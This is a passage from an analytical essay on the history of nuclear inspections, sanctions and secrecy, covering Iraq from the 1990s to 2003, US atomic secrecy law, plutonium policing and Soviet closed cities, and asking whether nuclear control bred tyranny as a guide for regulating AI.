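The Council had expected all this to take months. Instead, a permanent monitoring system followed in 1994, and the IAEA's team carried out about 1,500 visits and interviews over the next four years. Most were at places with no nuclear material, such as machine-tool factories and chemical plants, whose equipment might one day help make a bomb. Inspectors recorded the serial numbers of machine tools all over the country and came back to check them. They also followed up rumours. An American dam expert examined a dam near Mosul that supposedly hid nuclear construction, and French military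 divers searched the Tigris for the cooling pipes of a reactor said to lie under a housing complex, but neither search found anything.

Mistakes could hurt Iraq too. Kelley reports that samples contaminated at the IAEA led to false accusations against it.

Kelley also describes how the arrangement began to sustain itself. Iraq had set up an office to deal with the inspectors, and after 1995 the two sides grew comfortable with each other. Each existed because of the other, and small steps forward let both show progress and keep their jobs. This is the closest thing in the history of nuclear inspection to the self-perpetuating bureaucracy that critics of international control fear, although it had little power of its own to punish.

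### Imports and oil money

The embargo affected far more Iraqis than the inspections did. Before the embargo, Iraq imported about 70 per cent of its food and paid for it with oil. Resolution 687 allowed food imports once the sanctions committee, which included every Security Council member, was notified. Other essential civilian goods needed the committee's approval. But Iraq could not sell oil to pay for any of these imports.

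In April 1995 the Council offered a way round this, the Oil-for-Food Programme. Iraq could sell oil, but the buyers would pay into an account the UN controlled. The Iraqi government negotiated over the details for a year, complaining that the programme infringed its sovereignty, and the first oil flowed in December 1996. Between 25 and 30 per cent of the money went to victims of the invasion of Kuwait. Another part paid for the weapons inspections. The rest bought food, medicine and, later, equipment for infrastructure such as power stations and waterworks.

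Iraq chose its suppliers, but the UN had to approve its contracts, and any single member of the sanctions committee could put a contract on hold. The United States did this far more than any other member, often because civilian equipment might also have a military use. One foreign government could delay a pump for an Iraqi waterworks, and Iraq had no court to appeal to.

In May 2002 the Council simplified the system by letting most civilian goods through unless they were on a list of items with possible military uses. The IAEA would check contracts for nuclear items. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) shows that by the end of March 2003 the agency had reviewed 9,965 contract communications and found prohibited items in nine and goods on the list in 69, together fewer than one in a hundred. The nuclear suppliers' lists leave ordinary trade alone elsewhere,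 but in Iraq's case officials in Vienna reviewed it.

The controls also strengthened the dictatorship they were meant to restrain. Saddam Hussein's government introduced household rations soon after the embargo began. It kept distributing them under Oil-for-Food, except in the Kurdish north, so most Iraqi families depended on the government for their basic food. The government also took about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks from companies in the programme, according to an independent UN inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank.

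### The 1999 child mortality survey

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published the best-known evidence of the harm in 1999. It had surveyed 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq, which Saddam's government controlled. The results suggested that deaths of children under five had risen from 56 per thousand births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF's director said that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s.

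*Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compared that survey with three later ones, from 2004, 2006 and 2011. Each covered about 18,000 to 36,000 households across Iraq and asked women about all the children they had borne. All three put the child death rate in the late 1990s at around 40 per thousand, with only a slight rise in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 data to get the embargo lifted. The government had supplied the interviewers, so the falsification could have happened in people's homes or later, during data entry.

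An earlier survey, carried out in Baghdad in 1995 and also with government field staff, had led to an estimate that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. When interviewers went back to the same women with foreign supervisors, they could not confirm many of the reported deaths.

*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the Geneva advocacy group GICJ, rejects the finding of manipulation. The later surveys also have weaknesses. Women tend to leave out deaths from long ago, and the organisers of the 2004 survey thought their first results were so low that they interviewed every household again. But the three surveys agree closely, and Saddam's government was not involved in any of them, so the huge reported rise in child deaths almost certainly did not happen.

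This does not mean the embargo was harmless. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an Iraqi health ministry analysis reporting that health funding fell by 90 per cent during the 1990s, and describes malnutrition, medicine shortages and disease from dirty water. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian work in Baghdad, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in protest at the sanctions. Dyson and Cetorelli accept that the hardship was real but call sanctions a very small part of the troubles Saddam brought on Iraq. Their data cannot support that claim, because they measure how many children died and cannot separate the effects of the embargo from those of bombing and misrule.

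Both supporters and opponents of the invasion used the false figures. Opponents cited them as a warning. Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister in 2003, told the Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that child mortality had since dropped from 130 per thousand to 40, and presented this as a benefit of removing Saddam.

### Spying and the breakdown of 1998

The inspectors depended on the intelligence services of a few countries from the start. Almost all the early American inspectors came from the intelligence units of the US Department of Energy, according to Kelley, who came from one of its laboratories himself. Western intelligence officers briefed teams in Bahrain before they entered Iraq, and the teams stopped there again on the way out. The inspectors had good reason to rely on these services, because the IAEA had no centrifuge experts on its staff and Western services knew which machines European firms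 had sold to Iraq, down to the serial numbers.

By the late 1990s American intelligence was getting much more out of the arrangement. At UNSCOM's request, the United States installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded radio messages of the security services that were hiding weapons documents and also protected Saddam. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, summarises press reports that the information helped Washington choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. The Clinton administration replied that UN resolutions had called on governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and that Iraq was to blame if the same people guarded both the weapons and the regime.

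That defence does not cover a second operation. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment to listen to Iraqi military commanders. UNSCOM did not know about it, and the information had nothing to do with banned weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The White House insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). If the Post was right, the United States had used a UN inspectorate as cover for ordinary military espionage. Iran's later suspicion of inspectors had some basis.

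The US government also wanted more than disarmament. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in October 1998 Congress made replacing Saddam's government official American policy. Under Resolution 687, Iraq was to be allowed to sell its oil freely once it had disarmed. The United States, a permanent member of the Security Council, was now saying it would not honor those terms, which left Saddam with less reason to cooperate.

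Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. The inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Iraq then said it would not discuss their return until sanctions had been lifted. The IAEA reported that no nuclear disarmament issue remained unresolved by then, though it still had questions about the past. UNSCOM thought important chemical, biological and missile issues were still open. Russia, France and China wanted to lift the sanctions and rely on monitoring, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

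The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors would work for the UN rather than for their own governments. Iraq kept them out for nearly three years. It could therefore refuse even these controls, but doing so meant continued sanctions and further air strikes.

### Inspection under threat of war

In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration threatened to disarm Iraq by force, and Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors. On 8 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, which gave inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access" to any place or record in Iraq. Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* explains that they could enter Saddam's presidential sites without the special conditions that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general,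 had agreed with Iraq in 1998. They could also interview anyone, in Iraq or abroad, without an Iraqi official present. The resolution gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences". If inspectors reported obstruction, the Council would meet to consider it.

Inspections began on 27 November 2002. By the time the inspectors withdrew in March 2003, the IAEA had carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations and UNMOVIC 731 at 411 sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA announced hardly any of its visits in advance. Its inspectors went into universities, private companies and private homes. They copied 100 gigabytes of computer data, mostly from firms that traded abroad, and drove radiation detectors some 8,000 kilometres around the country, including residential areas.

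The inspections in Iraq came closer to searching ordinary people's lives than any other part of the nuclear record. In one former scientist's home, inspectors found many documents about enriching uranium with lasers, all of them about work before 1991. Iraq handed over a list of 430 technical staff from the old programme, with their current workplaces. The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it chose, but only two agreed to talk alone and without a tape recorder. The interviewees had reason to fear their own government. The inspectors, however, could not force anyone to speak or arrest them for refusing, and their searches concentrated on people with a professional connection to weapons or to trade.

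On 7 March 2003 the heads of both bodies reported to the Council. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003), Mohamed ElBaradei said the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He addressed the two best-known pieces of evidence to the contrary. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which American officials thought were for centrifuges. The IAEA had traced the design records back to before 1987 and concluded that the tubes were very probably for copying a rocket. It had also compared papers supposedly showing that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger with real correspondence from Niger's government, and found from their format and signatures that they were not authentic.

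Hans Blix, who now ran UNMOVIC, was more guarded. He reported that Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range but had still not accounted for many chemical and biological weapons it said it had destroyed in 1991. He said settling the main questions would take months. The German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, asked why the Council should abandon inspections when they were showing results.

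Iraq had to prove it no longer had banned weapons, but it had destroyed many of them in secret, without witnesses or good records. Blix thought Iraq should bear the burden of proof, since otherwise nobody could be confident that the programmes were over. But in June 2003, after the invasion, he told the Security Council that a missing item was not necessarily a hidden one (Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*). The governments that went to war had largely treated missing items as hidden ones.

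### Invasion and occupation

The United States, Britain and Spain sought a further resolution that would have opened the way to war, but withdrew it on 17 March when it was clear the Council would not adopt it. The invasion began within three days. American and British lawyers argued that no new vote was needed because the Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990, Resolution 687 had only suspended that authority in return for disarmament, and Iraq's breaches had revived it.

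Most international lawyers disagreed. The Council had authorised force in 1990 to free Kuwait, and it is hard to see how individual members could revive that authorisation when the Council would not. The American and British ambassadors had assured colleagues in November that Resolution 1441 contained no automatic trigger for war. Annan later called the invasion illegal.

The coalition then looked for the weapons itself. The Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand American, British and Australian staff, could go wherever it liked and question captured officials. Its first leader, David Kay, had led IAEA inspections in Iraq in 1991, and its second, Charles Duelfer, had been deputy head of UNSCOM. The group reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. It found old chemical shells but no militarily significant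 stocks. It also concluded that Saddam's main aim had been to escape sanctions, and that he had meant to recover the ability to make banned weapons once they were gone.

Supporters of the war emphasised Saddam's intentions. But the findings also suggest that inspections and sanctions together had worked, and that the war was not needed to disarm him. Because these controls were not mild, Iraq is a difficult case for anyone who thinks a mild regime is enough.

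The Coalition Provisional Authority governed Iraq from spring 2003, and Paul Bremer, an American diplomat, led it from May. The Council had not authorised the invasion, but on 22 May it recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers. It also lifted the trade embargo and put most of Iraq's oil income into a fund the Authority controlled.

Bremer ruled by decree. He barred senior members of Saddam's Baath party from public jobs, dissolved the army, opened most of the economy to foreign owners and capped income tax at 15 per cent. In March 2004 he closed a newspaper, al-Hawza, for inciting violence. Iraqis had no vote on any of this. The Authority handed power to an interim Iraqi government on 28 June 2004. Foreign troops stayed, and tens of thousands of civilians died in the violence of the following years.

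By the three tests, the Authority's rule was tyranny while it lasted, because it covered general political life, applied to every Iraqi, and left them no lawful way to remove it. Saddam's rule had also been tyranny, and far more murderous, but the Authority's rule still meets the tests.

### How much of this was the regime's doing

Iraq is stronger evidence against the nonproliferation regime than its defenders usually admit. Without a ban on weapons of mass destruction, the American and British governments would have lacked their main public argument for invading, and without Resolution 687 they would have lacked their legal one. Twelve years of inspections had also accustomed governments to outsiders searching Iraq, holding its money and bombing it when it refused to cooperate. State pressure is part of the regime, and inspectors got back into Iraq in 2002 because the United States was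 threatening war. Defenders therefore can't dismiss the invasion as the work of states outside the regime.

According to Kelley, Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 partly because it thought it could be next after Iraq. The Security Council did not authorise the later attacks on Iran either.

However, the inspectors could not have ruled Iraq and did not help anyone else to do so. Twelve days before the invasion, they told the Council in public that they had found no revived nuclear programme, although its most powerful member wanted to hear the opposite. The Council refused to authorise the war. An army of well over 100,000 soldiers put Bremer in Baghdad. The governments that sent it also had reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons, including Saddam's record of aggression and a hope of spreading democracy. An American government that wanted Saddam gone might have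 found another justification, though persuading Britain would have been harder.

The controls before the war are harder to excuse, because the Council itself imposed them, but it imposed them on a country that had just invaded and annexed its neighbour. North Korea's nuclear cheating, which the IAEA exposed two years later, did not lead to comparable controls. Oil-for-Food came from an unusual combination of a defeated aggressor, an economy that depended on one export and a Council whose permanent members briefly agreed, though they no longer did by 1998.

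None of the measures used in Iraq became a standing model. Inspections in Libya, done with the government's consent, took two weapons experts about 30 person-days. Kelley, writing in 2023, knew of no similar weapons inspections since. The Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007 and lifted the last special restrictions on Iraq's civilian nuclear work in 2010. Iraq's compensation payments lasted longest, ending in 2022 after it had paid $52.4 billion.

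Iraq went back to ordinary IAEA safeguards. In 2012 the agency reached the "broader conclusion" that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material. Two years later, some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds were found in Mosul. Iraq reported them to the UN secretary-general instead of the IAEA, and Kelley took this as a deliberate snub. The UN Security Council did not send the special inspectors back.

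## Secrecy and policing inside countries

The best evidence for the view that nuclear control led to tyranny comes from inside countries, above all those that have the bomb. Many governments have searched homes, tapped telephones or imprisoned people to protect nuclear secrets and material, using powers that IAEA inspectors do not have.

### Secret from birth

American nuclear secrecy began with scientists. In 1940, before the United States entered the war, physicists began holding back their papers on splitting uranium and set up a committee to review new ones. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it.

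After the war, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic nuclear science open and restricted only the related technical information. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Liminal 1946* (2013), says the bill looked like something the scientists would have written. But Congress struggled to separate the science from the technology, and early in 1946 it learned of Soviet atomic spying in Canada and the United States. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law that August, controlled almost all atomic information.

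The Act created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, unless the government has released it. Other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

Information can be restricted even if it did not come from the government. A chemist working alone could discover a better way to enrich uranium and have no right to tell a colleague about it. Quist points out that she might not even be allowed to keep her own results. Under the 1946 Act, someone who passed on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Congress has never controlled information so tightly on any other subject.

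The law became milder within a decade. President Eisenhower wanted American companies to build power reactors and friendly countries to buy them, which was impossible if information about the reactors stayed secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged but made release easier. Officials now had to find only that publication posed no "undue risk", rather than that it would not harm national defence. They also had to keep reviewing what was still secret. From 1955 companies could get permits to use Restricted Data in civilian work.

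The government has seldom used the law against private citizens, partly because they have usually complied with its requests. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut part of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, and they did. Requests like these rarely reach a court, so counting lawsuits understates how much the law has suppressed.

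### The Progressive case

*The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, refused. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb from published sources and interviews. He wrote them up for the magazine to show that secrecy kept ordinary people out of the nuclear weapons debate without making them safer.

In February 1979 an editor sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine said it would publish anyway, and the government sued.

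On 26 March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted an injunction against publishing the article. He acknowledged a heavy presumption against stopping a publication in advance, and believed he was the first American judge to stop one in this way. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner.

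Warren reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, though the ruling would seriously infringe press freedom, while wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war that nobody could undo. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

This argument gives great weight to how terrible a nuclear war would be and little to how much one magazine article would raise the chance of it. A government could use the same reasoning to suppress almost anything it could connect to mass death. Goodale (1979) had pointed out another danger in *'Born Classified'*, a column published three days before the ruling. The government had to show only that the information met the definition in the Act and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act requires, not that anyone had classified the information or leaked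 it.

The magazine's lawyers soon learned that two government reports containing the same ideas had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, because officials had declassified them by mistake. In a second ruling that June, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren refused to lift the injunction. He held that the error had not put the reports in the public domain, and said he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them.

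Publication ended the case before an appeals court could decide it. On 16 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped the suit the next day. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of Wellerstein's history of the subject, asks whether the information had really been secret if Morland could uncover it.

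No higher court has decided whether the government can own an idea that a private citizen came up with independently, and the power to restrict such ideas still exists. In 2001 the secretary of energy declared privately developed information about enriching uranium with lasers to be Restricted Data. Under rules from 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary can make such a decision, and must do so personally and in writing.

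### The Oppenheimer hearing

To keep information secret, a government also has to decide whom to trust with it. The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations and loyalty" of people who needed access to Restricted Data. These investigations covered friends, relatives and political opinions as well as crimes.

Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war and then advised the government. He had many communist friends in the 1930s, and in 1943 he lied to security officers about an approach from one of them. Officials knew most of this when the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him in 1947. In 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which made him powerful enemies. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and Eisenhower cut off his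 access to secrets.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It had read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to see. The FBI was tapping his telephone, including his calls to those lawyers, and passed what it learned to Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, who wanted Oppenheimer removed. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because he had lacked enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The Commission agreed, four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

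Oppenheimer kept his job as head of a research institute in Princeton and went on lecturing and publishing. Nobody charged him with a crime. But the government had used a security procedure to punish him for advice it disliked, and other scientists could see the risk of giving such advice. In December 2022 the secretary of energy, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

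Nuclear secrecy was only partly to blame, because the fear of communism had other sources. In those years the US government ran loyalty checks on all its civilian employees, and schoolteachers and screenwriters who had nothing to do with nuclear weapons lost their jobs over their politics. The Atomic Energy Commission's rules gave Oppenheimer's enemies a convenient way to get rid of him.

### Forecasts of a plutonium police state

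In the early 1970s the nuclear industry expected to run largely on plutonium. Companies would extract it from spent fuel, ship it to factories and put it into new fuel, so tonnes of bomb-usable material would travel by road each year. In the law review article *Policing Plutonium*, Ayres (1975) predicted what this would do to American freedoms.

He argued that because plutonium accounts were allowed an error of 0.5 per cent, a patient employee might collect enough for a bomb before anyone noticed, so the authorities would want to know more about employees. Congress had just allowed the Commission to investigate plutonium workers on the same grounds as people with access to secrets. At the Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma, workers had to take lie detector tests that included questions about whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters or had had an affair with a colleague.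 Those who refused were demoted.

The next step was surveillance of outsiders. A report to the Commission had recommended preparing for an attack by fifteen trained men and described infiltrating potential groups of thieves as the most important part of intelligence. Ayres doubted that judges would do much to restrain such surveillance. Judges had refused none of the 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972.

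An actual theft would be much worse. Plutonium in a closed container is hard to detect from a distance, so police would have to search houses and cars one by one. Ayres thought courts would allow searches of whole neighbourhoods, since the Supreme Court had already accepted area-wide warrants for building inspections. If the thieves threatened a city, the president might send troops, impose a curfew and let the military try civilians. If the authorities had only hours, they might resort to brutal interrogations. Ayres wrote that such measures "would approach the establishment of tyranny".

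He wanted the government to weigh these costs before it licensed the industry, because afterwards each new restriction would seem necessary.

Robert Jungk, a writer and anti-nuclear campaigner, made a broader and angrier prediction. He coined the term "nuclear state" in February 1977 at a demonstration against a planned power station at Brokdorf in West Germany, where police used force against protesters, and his book *The Nuclear State* appeared in German that year. According to the Robert Jungk Bibliothek's *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy*, a sympathetic summary, he thought radioactive material would need guarding for so long that it would permanently change politics. He expected employers to check workers' politics and also look for any sign of instability, unruliness or an unorthodox way of life. Fear of terrorists and nuclear accidents would then lead governments to combine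 public and private databases into "a single warning and control system".

A few days after the Brokdorf demonstration, the press revealed that West German intelligence had illegally bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a manager at a company building a plutonium-fuelled reactor. The agents had wrongly suspected him of helping terrorists. The affair supported Jungk's warning, though it also became a national scandal and contributed to the interior minister's resignation in 1978.

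Others shared these fears. Around 1980 the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change* published a symposium on nuclear power and civil liberties. Its introduction, *The Setting*, called the industry's emphasis on security "inherently hostile to the American tradition of civil liberties". John Barton, a Stanford law professor, warned in *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency* that harsh measures in one emergency could become precedents for officials and courts, and that frightened citizens might demand more such measures.

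### What happened to the plutonium

By the time Jungk's book came out, the American plutonium industry had stalled. In October 1976 President Ford said that reprocessing should go ahead only if the world could control the risk of proliferation. President Carter deferred it indefinitely the following April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*. In his statement, on file at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Carter also denied federal money to an unfinished plant in South Carolina and said that nuclear power could be economical without reprocessing. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but uranium was cheap and no company built a commercial plant.

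The forecast was therefore never fully tested in the United States. Carter stopped the plutonium because of proliferation and cost, not out of concern for civil liberties, but his decision also removed the best excuse for watching American citizens.

France is a partial test of whether guarding plutonium leads to political tyranny. It has separated plutonium on a large scale for decades, and lorries carry it under guard about 1,000 km from La Hague, in Normandy, to a fuel factory in the south. After Greenpeace activists stopped one convoy in 2003, the government made information about such shipments a defence secret. But France has not had martial law or house-to-house searches for plutonium. Britain, which also reprocessed fuel, created an armed nuclear police force whose powers normally apply only at nuclear sites, within five kilometres of them and along transport routes.

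Large stocks of plutonium did build up. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the declared civilian total at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, or more than 47,000 significant quantities. Britain held 140.9 tonnes and France 113.7 tonnes. Most of the civilian plutonium is stored at a few guarded sites, so monitoring it does not involve watching the public.

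Some of what Ayres feared happened anyway. American nuclear power workers now undergo background checks, psychological assessments and random drug tests, although their reactors do not run on plutonium fuel. In December 2005 *U.S. News & World Report* revealed that, since the September 2001 attacks, federal agents had secretly measured radiation without warrants at more than a hundred Muslim sites around Washington, including mosques and homes. The government said the monitoring was legal. Ayres had expected the authorities to search whole neighbourhoods after a theft, but these agents chose sites largely by religion when nobody had stolen anything.

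The industry Ayres wrote about may also be coming back. In May 2026 the US government began negotiating with five companies over nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium that they might turn into reactor fuel, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The companies must submit detailed security plans. No operating American reactor is designed for such fuel, and one nuclear engineer doubts that start-ups could store plutonium properly (Kovac, 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*). If the plan succeeds, Ayres's questions about employees and shipments will need answers again.

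### Closed cities and captive scientists

The Soviet Union built ten closed cities for its nuclear weapons programme, which had about 700,000 residents by the end of the Soviet period. The cities did not appear on public maps, and most had code names made from a larger city's name and a post-box number, such as Arzamas-16. Fences and guards surrounded them, and visitors needed permits. In Ozersk, which made plutonium, residents at first could not leave town or write to relatives outside. In return they got better food and housing than most Soviet citizens. Many later wanted to keep the fences, and the cities are still closed.

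Secrecy also hid disasters from their victims. When a waste tank exploded near Ozersk in 1957, the authorities moved more than 10,000 people from the contaminated area over the next two years without telling them why. The government did not admit the accident until 1989.

Democracies did some of the same things. Los Alamos remained a gated town until 1957. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American bomb programme injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. A 1947 Atomic Energy Commission memo advised against releasing documents on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits, reasons unrelated to stopping the bomb's spread. A presidential committee published the evidence in 1995, after journalists and members of Congress had pursued the story for years.

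Dissenting scientists in authoritarian states had far less protection than Oppenheimer. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his access to secret work in 1968 after his essay on peace and freedom appeared abroad. In 1980 the authorities exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he stayed for almost seven years. In Iraq, Hussain al-Shahristani refused to work on a bomb for Saddam Hussein. He was tortured and spent more than a decade in prison until he escaped during the 1991 war. Iran hanged the nuclear scientist Shahram Amiri in 2016 for giving secrets to the United States. Much less is known about how North Korea treats its nuclear scientists, because hardly any have been able to speak freely to outsiders.

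Courts did not always protect people in democracies either. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor, described the country's nuclear weapons programme to a London newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, drugged him and took him back to Israel by ship. A court convicted him in a closed trial, and he served eighteen years, more than eleven of them in solitary confinement. The government has restricted his travel and his contact with foreigners since his release.

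### Power in the presidency

Two American scholars argue that the bomb changed democracy by giving presidents more power. The historian Garry Wills, in *Bomb Power* (2010), traces the modern presidency to the Manhattan Project, which spent about $2 billion while most of Congress knew nothing about it. He thinks presidents learned from it to rely on secret money and secret organisations. Because a nuclear attack could come at any moment, the emergency never ended, and presidents could claim wartime powers permanently. They then used these powers for covert operations and undeclared wars that had little to do with nuclear weapons.

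Elaine Scarry, a Harvard literary scholar, goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that a constitution should make it hard to go to war by requiring many people to agree. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and an army needs soldiers who are willing to fight. Nuclear weapons bypass both checks, because one person can order the deaths of millions in minutes. Congress has not formally declared war since 1942. Scarry concludes that nuclear weapons and democracy cannot coexist, and wants to abolish the weapons.

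The president does have sole authority to order a nuclear strike, which is alarming by the test of contestability because no court or vote in Congress could stop an order in the minutes available. Wills's wider history is less convincing, because presidents had claimed sweeping emergency powers long before 1945. Lincoln suspended the right to challenge imprisonment in court, and Roosevelt interned more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent. Sole authority also began partly as a restraint, when Truman took the decision away from his generals after Nagasaki. The bomb probably strengthened a trend that two world wars had already started.

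### Having the bomb and forbidding it

Most of these abuses came from having nuclear weapons or trying to get them. Closed cities, secret injections and a president's power to launch a war alone all existed in countries with weapons programmes. Sweden, Canada and Japan have accepted the ban and its inspections without any of these things. The Atomic Energy Act is also twenty-four years older than the NPT, so the treaty cannot have caused it.

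But the two cannot be separated completely. Secrecy was also an early form of nonproliferation, so some of the intrusion does count against the ban. The 1946 Act stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The government defended the *Progressive* injunction as a way to keep other countries from getting hydrogen weapons.

Controlling knowledge intrudes on people more than controlling material does, because many people can hold the same idea and someone like Morland can arrive at it independently. To contain an idea, a government has to control what people publish and decide whom to trust, which leads to questions about their friends and politics. Proposals to restrict AI research would face the same difficulty.

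In democracies, several things kept this secrecy and policing from spreading into general political life. The law covered one subject, so newspapers could attack nuclear policy freely if they left out the technical details. Companies that wanted to sell reactors pressed for more openness. People could also object in court, and sometimes even the guilty succeeded. A Dutch court convicted A. Q. Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons.

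However, judges gave people less protection than the American cases might suggest. Warren ruled for the government twice, and no court reviewed the decision against Oppenheimer. The injunction against *The Progressive* ended because a newspaper printed the secret first. The newspaper was able to do this because the injunction named only the magazine and its staff, whereas a Soviet editor would have needed a censor's approval to print anything.

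## Competing explanations for why control did not spread

The record so far suggests that nuclear control stayed narrow because of how governments designed it. Inspectors could track a scarce material instead of people, their mandate covered one subject, and governments kept control of enforcement. If so, an AI ban with the same features might stay narrow too.

But the nuclear ban also had advantages that nobody designed. Few countries wanted the bomb, and no company could get rich by selling it. The strongest powers kept their own weapons, and they distrusted one another too much to build a strong common authority. If these circumstances were the main reason control did not spread, a ban that copied the design could still turn out very differently.

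Most scholars have studied the related question of why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Their answers matter here because a ban that hardly anyone wants to break needs little policing.

### Few countries wanted the bomb

At a news conference in March 1963, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy about the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy, 1963). In a later answer, also quoted in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012), he raised the possible number to 25, but today there are nine nuclear powers.

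Kennedy had received a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, a month earlier. Carl Robichaud, a specialist in nuclear policy, describes it in the magazine Asterisk. McNamara thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others might follow as the cost fell. At the time, people commonly assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation.

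American intelligence analysts separated ability from intention more carefully. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (June 1963) also named eight countries that could build a nuclear force within ten years, with Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa. The analysts estimated that a minimal programme would cost $140–180 million up to the first test, and that Canada could test a device within one or two years of deciding to, and Sweden within two or three. But they believed that only China had started a weapons programme and that, of the others, only Israel was likely to try in the next several years. They expected political will and strategic aims to matter more than money or skill.

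They were right. Four of the ten countries on the two lists built bombs: China, Israel, India and South Africa, which later dismantled its six. Pakistan and North Korea, the only other countries to build bombs since 1963, were on neither list. Both were poorer than Canada or Italy but had stronger motives.

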